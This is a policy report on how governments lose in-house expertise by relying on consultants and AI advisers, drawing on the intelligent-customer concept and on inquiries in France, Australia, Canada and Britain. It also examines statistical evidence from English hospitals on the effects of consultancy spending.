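# Loss of government in-house expertise through dependence on AI advice

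## What in-house expertise does for a government

Governments do some of the analysis behind their decisions themselves and buy the rest. Management consultancies and contractors have long sold them cost estimates, reviews and policy recommendations. Officials now also use AI systems, mostly large language models, to analyse evidence or recommend policy. This report calls such systems AI advisers. In-house expertise is the knowledge and analytic skill of a government's permanent staff. The worry is that a government that relies on outside advisers for long enough will lose this expertise and no longer be able to tell good advice from bad.

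Suppose a minister for social care has until Friday to accept or reject a proposal from an outside adviser. The state pays a home-care grant of £5,000 a year to each of 400,000 people, and the adviser recommends replacing it with a voucher worth £4,000. This would save £400 million a year if every recipient stayed at home. The adviser puts the saving at £300 million because he expects 1% of recipients to cope less well and move into residential care, which costs the state £25,000 a year more per person than the voucher. The minister asks what happens if the 1% is wrong. Nobody in her department can redo the analysis, because the officials who built the last model of the grant have left. Their successors can summarise the adviser's paper but would have to send her question back to him. She is entitled to reject the proposal, but it's much less clear what grounds she would have for doing so.

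A department with its own analysts would have started work long before Friday. *Analysis in policy*, the Government Analysis Function's guide for British civil service analysts, covers their work from scoping the problem with the people who need the answer, through designing, conducting and checking the analysis, to delivering it. *Policy officer*, an occupational standard for a related job, adds developing options and advising ministers on them.

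In the voucher case, whoever scopes the work rules out some answers by choosing the question, because "How can we spend less on the grant?" and "How can we keep people out of residential care?" lead to different lists of options. Someone then has to find out what happened to recipients in places where support fell, compare the voucher's cost with that of other schemes, and question the adviser about the 1%. Someone also has to remember what the department has tried before. If it dropped a voucher fifteen years ago because no care firm would serve remote villages at the price, the only record may be a file nobody opens or the memory of one official near retirement.

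### Doing an analysis and judging one

British guidance already separates the person who does the analysis from the person who accepts it. The Government Analysis Function's *The AQuA Book* (2025) is the official handbook on the quality of government analysis. A draft chapter, *Roles and the analytical lifecycle*, describes a commissioner, who requests the work and accepts it as fit for purpose, an analyst, who carries it out, and an assurer, whose findings the analyst must act on. In the voucher case, the adviser is the analyst and the minister's department is the commissioner, but there is no assurer.

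A commissioner can do the job without being able to do the analyst's, if she knows enough to specify, judge and refuse what a supplier offers. Safety regulators call such a buyer an "intelligent customer". They have had to be fairly exact about what this requires, because companies that run dangerous sites hire contractors to analyse the dangers. A council engineer who has never driven a paving machine is an intelligent customer if she can set the depth of a new road surface, have a core drilled to check it, and refuse to pay if it is too thin.

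*Intelligent customer capability*, from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), says that a company buying in a safety analysis must be able to confirm that the contractor is qualified and the method appropriate, ask the right questions, and understand the limits of the result. The company need not know enough to carry out the detailed analysis itself. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) expects the same of companies that run nuclear sites, and its *Licensee Core Safety and Intelligent Customer Capabilities* (2024) adds that the buyer must check the contractor's data and assumptions and be able to challenge the work. The term "intelligent customer" has since spread to ordinary government purchasing. Civil Service World's *Government 'lacks capability' to address longstanding digital procurement issues* reports that Members of Parliament blamed failed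 digital programmes on a government that "struggled to act as an 'intelligent customer'".

The voucher shows how far judgement can get without the skill of production. Call the share of recipients who move into residential care *s*. The yearly saving, in millions of pounds, is then

400 − 10,000*s*

because the state saves £1,000 on each of 400,000 people and spends £25,000 more on each person who moves. At 1% the saving is £300 million, as the adviser claims. At 4% it is zero. An official who could never have built the adviser's model can do this sum, and it tells the minister that her decision turns on whether the true share is nearer 1% or 4%. She can put that question to a second adviser, or to the managers of care homes.

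If the adviser had instead forgotten residential care altogether, the paper would show a saving of £400 million and every sum in it would be correct, so an official who checked the sums would find nothing wrong. To notice the gap, she would have to know something that isn't in the paper, and the person most likely to know it is someone who has built a costing of her own and had to decide what to include. A social worker might notice it too, so the knowledge needed is partly knowledge of the field and only partly skill with models. The ability to judge a costing seems to depend most on experience of producing one when something has been left out, and rather little when the error is on the page.

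ONR expects the people who judge outside work to be "suitably qualified and experienced", and people usually get that experience by doing the work themselves. A department that stops doing its own analysis may still judge other people's quite well for ten years because it has staff who used to do it, and discover the problem only when they retire. ONR seems aware of this risk, since it tells established operators to consider how their core capability might degrade if they contract out major parts of their technical work. Contractors can also act as the intelligent customer if they work inside the organisation and follow its procedures, although direct employment is generally the most secure arrangement.

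Governments can apply lessons from nuclear safety only to a limited extent, because a nuclear operator judges an analysis against a written safety case and under a regulator's supervision. A minister judging a paper on care vouchers usually has no such document to check it against and no regulator supervising the decision.

### Buying something that is hard to judge

Economists classify goods by when the buyer can judge their quality. A department can specify printer paper in advance and check it on delivery. It can't fully specify a good canteen, but its staff will know after a month whether they have one. A credence good is one whose quality the buyer can't judge well even after using it, and *The management consultancy effect* (Sturdy, Kirkpatrick and colleagues, 2022) puts much management consulting in this class. Suppose a ministry follows advice to set up a training scheme for unemployed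 teenagers, and two years later more of them have jobs. The scheme may have worked, or the economy may have picked up, and the ministry can't observe what would have happened if it had ignored the advice.

This weakens market discipline, so a government that would drop a bad canteen contractor may keep a bad adviser for years. Its main protection is to judge the reasoning behind the advice before acting on it, which takes the skills described in the last section.

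A government can lose those skills through hollowing out, in which its own capacity shrinks as its work moves to outside suppliers. For example, an education ministry might have statisticians who forecast how many school places each town will need. In a year when it is short of staff, the ministry reasonably starts buying the forecast from a supplier. The statisticians gradually move to other posts, and the ministry sees no reason to replace them. When a mayor later complains that the forecast for her town is far too high, the ministry can only forward the complaint to the supplier.

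The National Audit Office, which audits British public spending for Parliament, warns departments in *Lessons learned* (2025) against dependence on consultants, which it describes as "repeatedly using external consultants for the same tasks". The Cabinet Office, the ministry that sets the rules on hiring consultants, defines their role as providing advice that fills a knowledge gap and falls outside the organisation's everyday work. A department that buys the same advice every year is therefore not closing its knowledge gap.

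### The minister as amateur

Ministers depended on experts long before they could hire consultancies. The German sociologist Max Weber (1864–1920) made this point in his posthumous *Economy and Society*. *Weberian Bureaucracy* (Sager and Rosser, 2021) summarises his model of modern administration as a hierarchy of professional, rule-bound public servants with specific competences. Weber thought that the political master of such a body is like a dilettante facing an expert, whether that master is a king, an elected president, a parliament or a whole people voting in referendums. According to Weber, Frederick the Great's decrees to abolish serfdom came to nothing because his officials ignored them as the passing ideas of an amateur.

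The experts Weber wrote about were permanent officials, and he didn't regard them as neutral. He thought they guard their knowledge, hide behind official secrecy and prefer a poorly informed parliament. So a minister may have good reason to want outside advice as a check on her own department. The rulers he described did something similar when they set experts against one another in councils and called for written opinions. He also held that a constitutional king often steered his officials better than an absolute monarch could, because the king learned things from public criticism that his officials would not tell him.

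A minister with a capable civil service already depends on its expertise, which limits her control. Moving that expertise outside changes whom she depends on, from officials who answer to her and will still be there when the policy fails, to a supplier whose contract may have ended by then. If the outside adviser is the only expert left, she may also lose the ability to use officials and outside advisers to challenge each other.

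Weber added that being indispensable does not by itself bring power. If it did, he remarked, slaves would have ruled the societies that depended on their labour. The same caution applies to advisers of every kind.

### Four claims

The case for worrying about lost expertise is a chain of four claims:

- Skill: reliance on outside advice reduces in-house skill.
- Checking: reduced skill weakens the checking of advice.
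- Control: weak checking shifts control from the official to the adviser.
- Reversal: the shift is hard to undo.

The four claims need separate evidence, because each could be false while the others are true. Their probabilities also multiply, so someone who gives each claim an 80% chance of being true if the earlier ones are true should give all four together only about a 40% chance (0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41).

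Following the same departments for several years would help test the claim that relying on outside advice erodes officials' skills. The claim would gain support if departments that buy more advice later lose analysts, or if their staff do worse when working unaided, while similar departments that buy less advice see neither change. A correlation between thin skills and heavy use of consultants would prove little, because departments may hire consultants to fill gaps they already have. The claim would be weakened if staff learned from consultants and stopped needing them. The National Audit Office says this can happen, but it also heard that officials often leave the handover of knowledge to the end of a project, when everybody has moved on to the next problem. The claim is also hard to test because the British government collects figures on what it spends on consultants but not on how it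 uses them. With AI advisers, officials may keep their posts but undergo deskilling, in which they lose a skill or never develop it because a tool does the work.

The checking claim is easier to test, at least in principle. Researchers could give the same flawed advice to officials with more and less analytic skill, allow them the same time, and count the flaws they catch. It would count against the claim if the less skilled officials caught as many, or if a routine such as a second opinion made up the difference. Weak checking can also have another cause. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2025) applies the economic theory of delegation to AI, and one of the tensions it identifies is "assessability", the difficulty of seeing how a complex system reached its output. Even a department with excellent analysts would face that difficulty. A finding that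 officials check AI advice badly therefore supports the claim only if better-trained officials check it better.

Strong evidence that control has moved from a minister to an adviser would be decisions that change when only the advice changes, even where the advice is wrong. The minister would then keep formal authority, the recognised right to decide, while the adviser would have real authority, which is effective control over the outcome. A high rate of acceptance doesn't show this, since a sensible minister accepts good advice most of the time. The claim would be weaker if ministers turned down advice they could not fault because voters disliked it or the treasury wouldn't pay. It would also be weaker if advisers supplied what the minister wanted all along. Sturdy and colleagues note that clients sometimes hire a leading consultancy to gain legitimacy, in which case the client influences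 the consultant.

There is some theoretical reason to expect that lost expertise would be hard to rebuild. Wuttke and colleagues argue that once AI replaces human expertise, lost capability and sunk costs limit a government's power to renegotiate or revoke the delegation. A government that has let its forecasters go has also lost the people who would train new ones. The claim would be stronger if there were cases of governments that tried to take analysis back and failed, or needed a decade and a great deal of money, and weaker if there were cases of governments that managed it in two or three years. Switching suppliers shouldn't count as a reversal, because the department is no better able to judge the new one.

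Australia offers something close to a test of whether a government can recover in-house expertise. Since 2023, its public service has worked under a framework meant to "wind back excessive outsourcing", which names core work that only its own staff should do. A rise in permanent staff would be weak evidence of recovery, but the evidence would be stronger if the new staff could redo an analysis that their department used to buy, or find a mistake in one.

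## What inquiries found about governments and consultancies

The best-known argument that outside advice erodes officials' skills comes from *The Big Con* (2023), by the economist Mariana Mazzucato and Rosie Collington. The book argues that governments have become dependent on large consultancies because each contract leaves officials less able to do the next piece of work themselves. Since 2022, parliaments and auditors in France, Australia, Canada and Britain have investigated their governments' use of these firms. They looked mostly at money and contracts, so they only partly tested the argument.

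### The argument of *The Big Con*

Suppose a health ministry pays a firm to plan its winter vaccination campaign. The ministry may be short of staff, or the firm may have offered a low price to get its first contract, which E-International Relations' *Review* lists among the tactics the book describes. The officials who would have planned the campaign don't learn how many nurses a clinic needs or which villages run out of vaccine first. By the following winter only the firm's staff know these things, so the ministry hires the firm again. After a few more winters, nobody at the ministry has ever planned a campaign, and the ministry can no longer do without the firm.

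The argument depends on learning by doing, the idea that people gain some skills only by doing the work. Ivan Radanović, who reviewed the book favourably, describes a spiral in which governments that don't cultivate knowledge among their own staff depend more and more on consultancies' expertise. If that is right, using consultants would raise later demand for them regardless of need, an effect called demand inflation.

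Mazzucato and Collington describe two practices that would make the spiral harder to leave. In *Consultants and the crisis of capitalism*, a summary of their book published by Social Europe, they argue that consultancies draw able young people away from public service with higher pay, so a ministry that has lost its planners struggles to replace them. They also think that consultancies profit from creating an impression of value. This is easier with a credence good, whose quality buyers struggle to judge even after buying it. The E-International Relations reviewer thinks inexperienced clients are particularly at risk.

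The book supports the argument mainly with case histories. One is about a university hospital that Stockholm began building in 2010 at an estimated cost of €1.4 billion. As Radanović retells it, consultants from PwC and EY said they would control costs, but the budget left out vital equipment. More consultancies joined the project, and by the time it was finished in 2018 it had cost a billion euros more than estimated. No public official seems to have noticed the missing equipment in time, and omissions are the errors that officials are least likely to catch if they have never prepared a cost estimate themselves. But a city builds a hospital like this perhaps once in a generation, so its officials may never have had the skill they are said to have lost.

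A second case, France's Covid vaccination campaign, provides weaker evidence. Mazzucato and Collington point out that consultancies were deeply involved in the campaign, and that by early January 2021 France had given only 5,000 doses, while Germany had given 316,000 and Spain 139,000. These figures cover only the first days of a long campaign, and they don't separate the consultants' effect from other differences between the three countries, such as whom each government chose to vaccinate first.

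### What the critics say

The E-International Relations reviewer calls the book deliberately polemical, with evidence selected to drive the argument. He would have liked to read about consultants who left a government more capable than they found it. I think this is a serious objection, because a collection of failures doesn't show how often consultancy fails. Every story in the book could be true even if half of all contracts left officials more skilled.

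Another objection is that the skills gap often comes first. British departments told the National Audit Office that pay restrictions and intermittent hiring restrictions make it hard to recruit and keep skilled staff, and some have used consultants to fill the gaps. *Hollowed-Out Government* (Dent, 2025), a pamphlet for the Young Fabians, a group on the British left, adds a political motive. A minister who has promised a smaller civil service can hire consultants without breaking the promise, because consultants don't count towards the headcount. One former civil servant told Dent that record spending on consultants came from ministers' "obsession with headcount". Dent also thinks that contracting out has eroded the state's ability to learn by doing, so he doesn't treat hiring limits as an alternative explanation to the spiral.

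The two explanations lead to different advice. Suppose a statistics unit needs ten people, ministers cap it at six, and it pays a firm to do the work of the other four. If ministers then ban the firm, that work goes undone. If they lift the cap instead, the unit can hire four statisticians, provided it can pay enough and someone inside can train them. *The Big Con* implies that the training will be harder the longer the firm has been there, but if the cap was the whole problem, the unit should recover quickly. Britain removed its cap on civil service numbers in 2024, so it may eventually provide some evidence.

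Governments also have no reason to keep some skills in-house. The National Audit Office notes that consultants sometimes supply niche skills that a department needs only occasionally. A ministry that auctions radio frequencies once every ten years would waste money by employing an auction designer permanently, and it loses nothing by hiring a consultant for each auction. The spiral is a much more plausible account of work that recurs every year.

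### Advice, extra hands and endorsement

Inquiries into consultants usually start from total spending, which combines purchases as different as advice, extra labour and endorsement. For example, a tax authority with forty local offices might pay a firm to advise it on whether to close thirty of them. It might decide on the closures itself and hire twenty temporary workers to move the files. Or its chief executive might privately decide to close the thirty offices, then seek endorsement by commissioning a report that recommends the closures, to show an angry parliament.

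Only advice bears directly on whether control passes to the adviser. The workers who move the files have no say in the closures, and a firm hired for its endorsement is doing what its client wants. Temporary workers can still affect in-house skill, because if they run the authority's database for five years, its permanent staff may forget how to run it.

Official categories separate advice from extra labour fairly well. Britain's Cabinet Office distinguishes consultancy, which is advice from outside the organisation's structure, from "contingent labour", which is temporary staff working within it. Australia's finance ministry similarly defines a consultant as someone who gives an independent view to help an agency decide, and a contractor as someone who produces the agency's own work under its supervision.

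Governments don't budget separately for endorsement, and a report bought to justify a decision looks much like one that led to it. The evidence that governments buy endorsement at all comes mainly from critics of the consulting industry. Dent lists "external validation to justify decisions" among the unspoken reasons officials and ministers turn to consultancies, and Radanović reports the book's claim that governments hire consultants to protect themselves from the political risk of unpopular economic measures.

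### France: the Senate inquiry of 2022

A committee of inquiry set up by the French Senate, the upper house of parliament, spent four months hearing 47 people under oath and sent out 131 questionnaires (Sénat, 2022). The official summary of its findings, *L'influence des cabinets de conseil sur les politiques publiques*, puts consultancy spending in 2021 at more than €1 billion. Ministries spent €893.9 million of this, and a sample of 44 public agencies spent the rest. Ministries had spent €379 million in 2018, according to the medical newspaper Le Quotidien du Médecin, so their spending more than doubled in three years. About half of what they spent in 2021 went on the work the senators considered most strategic, which is the part closest to advice.

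For much of the Covid work, consultants served as extra staff. In March 2020 a health ministry official told colleagues that he had found a logistics company that could start on Monday and set up a system to manage mask supplies for about €50,000. The company, Citwell, organised the supply, storage and distribution of masks, and later handled other protective equipment, medicines and vaccines. Ministries placed at least 68 orders during the pandemic, worth €41 million in total. McKinsey supplied daily figures on the vaccination campaign and placed a "liaison agent" between the health ministry and the state's own public health agency. The agency's staff asked McKinsey to stop demanding reports at three in the afternoon on work they had begun at nine that morning.

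The senators found dependence, especially in computing. When the government changed how it calculates housing benefit, it lacked confidence in the computer systems of the fund that pays the benefit. It paid McKinsey €3.88 million across four orders to check those systems and support the reform. The ministry responsible called the consultants' technical mastery a necessary and decisive contribution. McKinsey was acting as what the British guidance calls the assurer, and the state had to buy the checking as well.

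The evidence is mixed on whether officials could judge consultants' work. The education ministry received two studies from McKinsey, on merit pay for teachers and on how schools are run, as part of a contract worth €496,800. The ministry told the inquiry that it couldn't determine the studies' direct consequences, as one would expect of a credence good. But the state's own evaluators had criticised some consultants for knowing little about law or the public sector and for lacking rigour in both substance and form, which shows that these officials could still recognise poor work. The senators also complained that the state sometimes hired consultants for expertise it already had, which is wasteful but doesn't suggest that the state had lost that expertise.

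The senators' most relevant finding for control is that consultants usually rank the options they present. They are supposed to set out several scenarios with the advantages and drawbacks of each. In 2019 McKinsey received €327,060 to study who should run a new scheme that raised or lowered employers' unemployment insurance contributions. It described four ways of dividing the work between three agencies and concluded that one "seems to be the best solution". The senators argued that such a ranking inevitably narrows officials' room for manoeuvre, and they described consultants' influence on public decisions as proven.

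I don't think the example proves that much. Consultants ranked the options with the administration's agreement, and sometimes at its request, and a minister can ask for a recommendation without giving up control of the decision. To show the relevant kind of influence, the senators would have needed a case where a different recommendation would have led to a different decision. The government, its officials and the firms all told the inquiry that consultants had no influence on decisions, but they had obvious reasons to say so, and their denials don't settle the question either.

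More worryingly, consultants sometimes worked in "integrated teams" with officials. During the pandemic they wrote notes on the ministry's letterhead, and some had ministry email addresses. McKinsey said it would remain "behind the scene". Readers couldn't tell whether an official or a consultant had written a note, so they couldn't allow for a consultant's interests or ask who had checked the figures. The senators proposed banning consultants from using the administration's logo. They also wanted ministries to map their existing skills and plan which work to take back.

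The prime minister had issued new rules in January 2022, while the inquiry was still running. They aimed to cut spending on strategy and organisation consulting by 15% that year, a target the senators thought unambitious. The National Audit Office, which looked at France for comparison, reports that the rules also required officials to join consultants' teams as far as possible. It credits a new procurement unit and an internal consulting agency with helping to cut €191 million between 2021 and 2023.

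Legislation moved more slowly. A communist senator and a conservative senator who had led the inquiry together introduced a bill, which the Senate passed in October 2022 with no votes against. The bill then waited for nearly fourteen months in the Assemblée nationale, the lower house, according to a record of debate there. The house's law committee produced its report, *encadrant l’intervention des cabinets de conseil privés dans les politiques publiques* (Millienne and Sansu, 2024), in January 2024.

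### Australia: an audit and a scandal

Australia's government counted its outside workers in 2023 and found that agencies had used the equivalent of 53,900 full-time outside workers in 2021–22, on top of 144,300 public servants. Gallagher (2023), the minister responsible, announced the figures and blamed the previous government for what she called a shadow workforce. The largest group worked for outsourced service providers, a category that included cleaning, security and building management, which are not advice to ministers.

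Bajkowski (2023), in *APS tech recruitment failure casts $21 billion-long shadow workforce*, attributed the same audit's findings to pay. He thought the vast majority of these workers were computing contractors who wouldn't accept public salaries at least A$100,000 a year below the market rate. This is a strong form of the hiring-limits objection, but the audit could hardly support "vast majority", because agencies had assigned only half of the spending to any type of job.

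The Department of Finance's *Report on the 2023-24 Audit of Employment* (2025) gives a second, more useful count, which leaves out the service providers, covers 108 agencies and assigns 93% of spending to a type of job. It found that the agencies spent A$6.0 billion on outside labour, or one dollar in every sixteen they spent on running themselves.

| Type of outside labour, 2023–24 | Spending (A$ million) | Full-time equivalent workers |
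|---|---|---|
| Contractors (specialists working under supervision) | 3,961 | 12,700 |
| Labour hire (general staff working under supervision) | 1,475 | 7,840 |
| Consultants (independent advice) | 536 | 1,430 |

Advice therefore accounted for only 9% of the money. Computing was the most common type of job, at 31% of the workers, which supports Bajkowski's point about technology staff, though 31% is not a "vast majority". The defence portfolio alone spent 41% of the total. A reader who saw only the A$6.0 billion could easily overestimate how much the Australian government relies on outside advice. However, agencies also spent A$357 million on outside data and research staff, and only A$81 million of that went to consultants. The rest paid contractors and labour-hire workers to do analysis under supervision, the kind of work that would otherwise give permanent analysts experience.

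Neither audit tested whether officials could specify or judge what they bought. The first showed that some agencies knew little about their purchases, since some reported spending but no workers and others reported workers but no spending. The Department of Finance accuses the former government of using outside labour to keep an artificial cap on the size of the public service. On that account, the political decision to limit staff came before the outsourcing.

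The government's main response was the 2023 framework that reserves core work for public servants. The National Audit Office reports that Australia had 18,747 more permanent public servants in 2024 than a year earlier, and 2,285 fewer temporary ones. These figures don't measure the new staff's skills.

Australia's Treasury consulted a PwC partner, under confidentiality agreements, about new laws to stop multinational companies avoiding tax. He shared what he learned with colleagues, and the firm used it to win clients who wanted to get around the laws. A Senate committee published internal PwC emails about this in May 2023. The Treasury referred the matter to the federal police, and PwC sold its government consulting business for one Australian dollar.

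The affair, now a standard example of what is wrong with outside advice, was a breach of trust that even a Treasury full of excellent tax lawyers could have suffered. Its narrower lesson for in-house expertise is that the people who know best how a multinational will respond to a tax law are often those whom multinationals pay to reduce their tax, so a government that needs this knowledge has to get it from someone with an interest in the answer. Its own tax specialists can make it less reliant on such people and can question what they say.

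### Canada: the McKinsey contracts

The Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Professional Services Contracts* (2024) examines only one firm, McKinsey. It covers all 97 contracts that federal departments, agencies and state-owned companies awarded to the firm between 2011 and early 2023. The contracts were worth C$209 million and covered management consulting, computing and benchmarking (comparing an organisation's performance with that of others). Federal departments and agencies alone spent C$8.4 billion on these types of professional services in 2021–22. McKinsey received C$32.5 million of that, so the audit examined well under 1% of the market in detail.

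The audit is nevertheless the most direct official evidence on whether governments act as intelligent customers, because the auditors examined the contract files. In a representative sample of 33 contracts, they found 19 where the buyer couldn't demonstrate value for money. Some buyers hadn't shown why they needed the contract, some hadn't clearly stated what McKinsey should deliver, and some had no confirmation that they had received everything. In six of the 33, McKinsey hadn't delivered every item listed in the contract. In another five, the description of the work was so vague that the auditors couldn't tell whether McKinsey had delivered what the buyer ordered.

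A buyer can't reject poor work if the contract doesn't specify what was ordered. But lack of skill may not be the reason a contract is vague. The official may have been in a hurry, or may have known exactly what she wanted but not written it down because she had already chosen the firm. Some evidence points to the second explanation. Buyers awarded about 70% of the 97 contracts without competition, and four of the 28 competitions appeared to have been designed to suit McKinsey.

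The auditors also found eight chains of contracts, comprising 30 contracts worth about C$58 million. In each chain, a buyer gave McKinsey an initial contract and then further related work without competition. In half of the chains, the initial contract was also awarded without competition. *The Big Con* predicts this pattern, but the pattern also occurs when a client is pleased with the work, or when changing firms halfway through a project would cost more than it saved. Telling these explanations apart would require knowing whether the department's own staff could have done the later work if they had done the earlier work themselves, which contract files don't record.

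Canada had an official whose job included asking such questions. Its central purchasing department arranged some contracts for other departments, but didn't challenge buyers who gave one firm several similar contracts in a short period. The Auditor General made only one new recommendation, that every federal organisation should actively look for conflicts of interest among officials involved in purchasing. Earlier reviews had recommended remedies for the other faults, and the auditors preferred to ask departments to carry those out. *Professional Services Contracts*, the deputy auditor general's opening statement to a parliamentary committee (Hayes, 2025), shows that members were still examining the audit in October 2025.

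### Britain: the same findings for nearly twenty years

British auditors can't say how much the government spends on consultancy. Central government's spending rose 2% between 2017–18 and 2022–23 according to Treasury figures, from £1.33 billion to £1.36 billion. It rose 59% according to data from a software system that tracks purchases, from £1.40 billion to £2.23 billion. The National Audit Office found that departments define consultancy differently, and that one contract may now combine advice with temporary staff and the running of a service. The Home Office named a £51 million mobile communications programme as its largest consultancy contract, although much of the work wasn't consultancy in the usual sense.

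Departments told the auditors that they use consultants for project delivery, digital systems, policy development, research and evaluation. In a survey of officials, 86% said that consultants made a valuable contribution. Only 48 people answered that question. They worked in purchasing teams or were responsible for hiring consultants, so they were partly judging their own decisions. The result is still some evidence against the view that consultants sell only an impression of value. Consultants and departments agreed that the firms add less when the government uses them only as temporary workers in busy periods.

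The auditors found that departments often don't know what skills their own staff have, and that poor data prevents them from seeing which gaps they repeatedly hire consultants to fill. A department in that position could become dependent on consultants without noticing. The auditors didn't test officials' ability to judge advice. In January 2023 the Cabinet Office closed the government's in-house consulting service as part of an effort to reduce staff numbers. That year it also dropped its central controls on consultancy spending to save departments paperwork.

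Parliament's Public Accounts Committee, which examines government spending, has long made similar complaints. Vorster (2007) reported in *The House of Commons Public Accounts Committee accuses government of spending £3bn* that the committee had found departments hiring consultants before checking whether their own staff could do the job. WiredGov's *Government must bridge skills gap to cut staffing costs* (2016) records the committee's disappointment that departments hadn't properly addressed problems identified in 2010. By 2016, spending on consultants and temporary staff was rising again after Cabinet Office controls had helped to bring it down from a peak in 2009–10. The committee wasn't convinced that the Cabinet Office had a clear strategy for reducing the skills gap. This only modestly supports the claim that lost expertise is hard to rebuild, because governments may not have tried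 very hard.

### The cuts of 2025 and 2026

Several governments have since cut their spending on consultants. The Australian government says that in its first term, from 2022 to 2025, it saved A$5.3 billion on outside labour and other non-wage costs and converted 11,800 outside jobs into public service ones. It has promised to save a further A$6.4 billion. The job conversions matter more for expertise than the savings, because what the new employees learn can stay in the public service.

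In February 2025 the US General Services Administration, which handles much of the federal government's purchasing, asked agencies to review their contracts with the ten highest-paid consulting firms. It expected these firms to collect more than $65 billion in 2025 and later years. Agencies had to say which contracts were essential and plan to end the others. The list included Deloitte, but also companies such as Leidos and General Dynamics Information Technology, which mostly build and run computer systems, so a good deal of the $65 billion was for extra staff and equipment rather than advice. The administration was also cutting its own civilian workforce that year, so the review doesn't show whether an agency can replace outside advice with its own. If agencies use consultants because of hiring limits, some of this spending will probably return.

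Britain's Labour government stopped "non-essential" consultancy spending in July 2024 and promised to halve spending in later years. *Consultancy spend* (Trendall, 2026) reports that the government beat its first target, a cut of £550 million by March 2025. But the government measured this cut against the £1.5 billion that departments had planned to spend in those nine months. Subtracting £550 million leaves about £950 million, or roughly £1.27 billion a year, not far below the Treasury's figure of £1.36 billion for 2022–23. The two annual figures may use different definitions, but this rough comparison suggests that much of the saving may have been planned spending that departments did not carry out.

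The Public Accounts Committee was sceptical for a similar reason. In March 2026 it concluded that the government lacks accurate data and "therefore cannot set meaningful targets" (Markson, *MPs express doubts over plan to halve consultancy spend*, 2026). Public Finance's *PAC report questions government consultancy spend pledge* (2026) adds that departments were not following the Cabinet Office's instructions on consultancy and that nobody was monitoring them. The committee asked for a workforce plan, by May 2026, identifying the skills the government lacks. In July the Cabinet Office sent it a list of each department's ten largest suppliers and figures on past spending (Public Accounts Committee, *Government's use of external consultants* inquiry papers).

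According to WiredGov, the committee also wanted guidance for departments on how consultants use AI, which it thought had transformed the consulting industry since 2022. A department that has never bought an AI system may already be receiving analysis written partly with AI.

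## Measured effects of consultancy use and of staff capacity

*The Big Con* relies mostly on case histories, but researchers have since tested parts of its argument statistically. The most useful data come from English hospitals, where researchers could track yearly spending on consultants, and American highway departments, where they could compare road costs under different engineers.

### Consultancy spending in English hospitals

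English hospitals belong to trusts, public bodies within the National Health Service (NHS) that publish their own accounts. Sturdy and colleagues used accounts for the four financial years from 2009/10 to 2012/13 from trusts that provide acute care. Their data covered 128 trusts in the first year and 120 in the last, for a total of 495 trust-years (one trust in one year). The average trust spent about £1.2 million a year on consultants, and the median was £844,000. NHS accounting rules define consultancy as "objective advice and assistance" on strategy, structure, management or operations, so these figures should include less spending on extra labour than the totals parliamentary inquiries used.

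The researchers first used a regression to test whether a trust's spending in one year predicts its spending in the next, allowing for other differences between trusts, such as size, location, teaching status and local competition. An extra £1 of spending in one year was associated with 52 to 59 pence more the next, depending on which other factors they included.

Suppose one trust spent £1.3 million on consultants last year and a similar trust spent £1.2 million. If each extra pound is followed by 55 pence of extra spending the next year, the first trust should spend £55,000 more than the second this year, about £30,000 more next year and £17,000 more the year after that.

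Sturdy and colleagues interpret the result as demand inflation and link it to what earlier writers called a "vicious circle of addiction". The number supports a weaker claim. If a trust's spending this year is

*a* + *b* × (spending last year)

then spending settles at *a*/(1 − *b*) as long as *b* is below one, and it grows without limit only if *b* is one or more. With *b* at 0.55 and average spending of £1.2 million, *a* is £540,000. A trust that spends £3 million this year should then spend about £2.2 million next year. The regression therefore predicts that heavy users will cut back towards the average, which isn't how addiction usually works.

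If buying advice causes later purchases, an extra £100,000 this year would lead to a further £109,000 to £143,000 over all later years. This would count as demand inflation only if the need for advice stayed the same, which the regression can't show. A trust with three crumbling buildings will want advice year after year, unlike a trust with one new building. Because the regression doesn't give each trust its own baseline, it can't distinguish a lasting difference in need from a habit of buying advice. A single contract that runs from January to September also appears in two years' accounts, so it can look like repeat buying.

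Total NHS spending on consultants rose from £313 million in 2010 to £640 million in 2014. A coefficient of 0.55 is too low to sustain that growth by itself, so something else probably raised spending in many trusts at once. The accounts don't name the firms, so they don't show whether a trust rehired the same consultants or hired new ones.

### Higher spending and higher costs

Sturdy and colleagues then compared trusts' consultancy spending with their efficiency. They used the NHS Reference Cost Index, which compares a trust's costs with the sector average, and a cruder measure, total spending per bed. Trusts that spent more on consultants were less efficient on both measures. Moving from low to high consultancy spending was associated with an efficiency loss of 3.54% on the index and 8% on spending per bed. They also looked for a moderate level of use at which consultants improved efficiency,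 and found none.

These effects are large. The average trust had about 734 beds and spent about £391,000 on each, or roughly £290 million a year, so 8% is about £23 million. The average consultancy bill was only 0.4% of total spending. Bad advice on a long building contract might waste many times the adviser's fee, but it is hard to believe that this happened routinely.

The same team has also published a far smaller estimate. The University of Bristol's *Improving management consultancy use in the NHS*, which draws on a companion study by Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2019), puts the average loss at £10,600 per trust per year, on top of fees of £1.2 million. The percentages compare heavy users with light ones, while the £10,600 is an average across trusts, but the two results are still difficult to reconcile. On the smaller estimate, consultants barely changed a trust's other costs, so the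 trust lost roughly what it paid them. The team also found no significant effect on service quality, as rated by patients.

Inefficiency may lead trusts to hire consultants, rather than result from hiring them. Sturdy and colleagues tested this and found that a trust's efficiency in one year didn't predict its consultancy spending in the next, while past consultancy spending did predict lower efficiency. This is decent evidence against the simplest version of the objection, but it doesn't rule out the possibility that a new problem, such as a building project in trouble, leads a trust to hire consultants straight away and raises its costs for several years. The researchers accept that their results are "not absolute proof of causality".

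They suggest three ways consultancy could raise costs. Trusts have to negotiate and enforce more contracts, they may tolerate poor work from familiar suppliers, and they may weaken their own management. Only the last of these would be hollowing out, and spending figures can't separate it from the other two.

The study found that trusts that spent more on consultants also contracted out more of their non-clinical services, such as cleaning. Consultants may have steered the trusts towards outsourcing, or the trusts may have chosen outsourcing themselves and then hired consultants to arrange it.

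### Trusts with more managers

The University of Bristol team found that trusts with more managers used consultants more, a result it called surprising. If trusts used consultants to replace managers they had lost, those with the fewest managers should have used consultants most.

This counts against any account of hollowing out that relies on headcount and, at least in hospitals, against the hiring-limits explanation. Managers commission consultants, so a trust with more managers may simply have more projects on which somebody wants advice.

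The finding is much weaker evidence against the claim about skill. If a manager who used to forecast how many beds a hospital would need now sends the question to a firm every autumn, the number of managers stays the same, but the trust may lose its ability to forecast.

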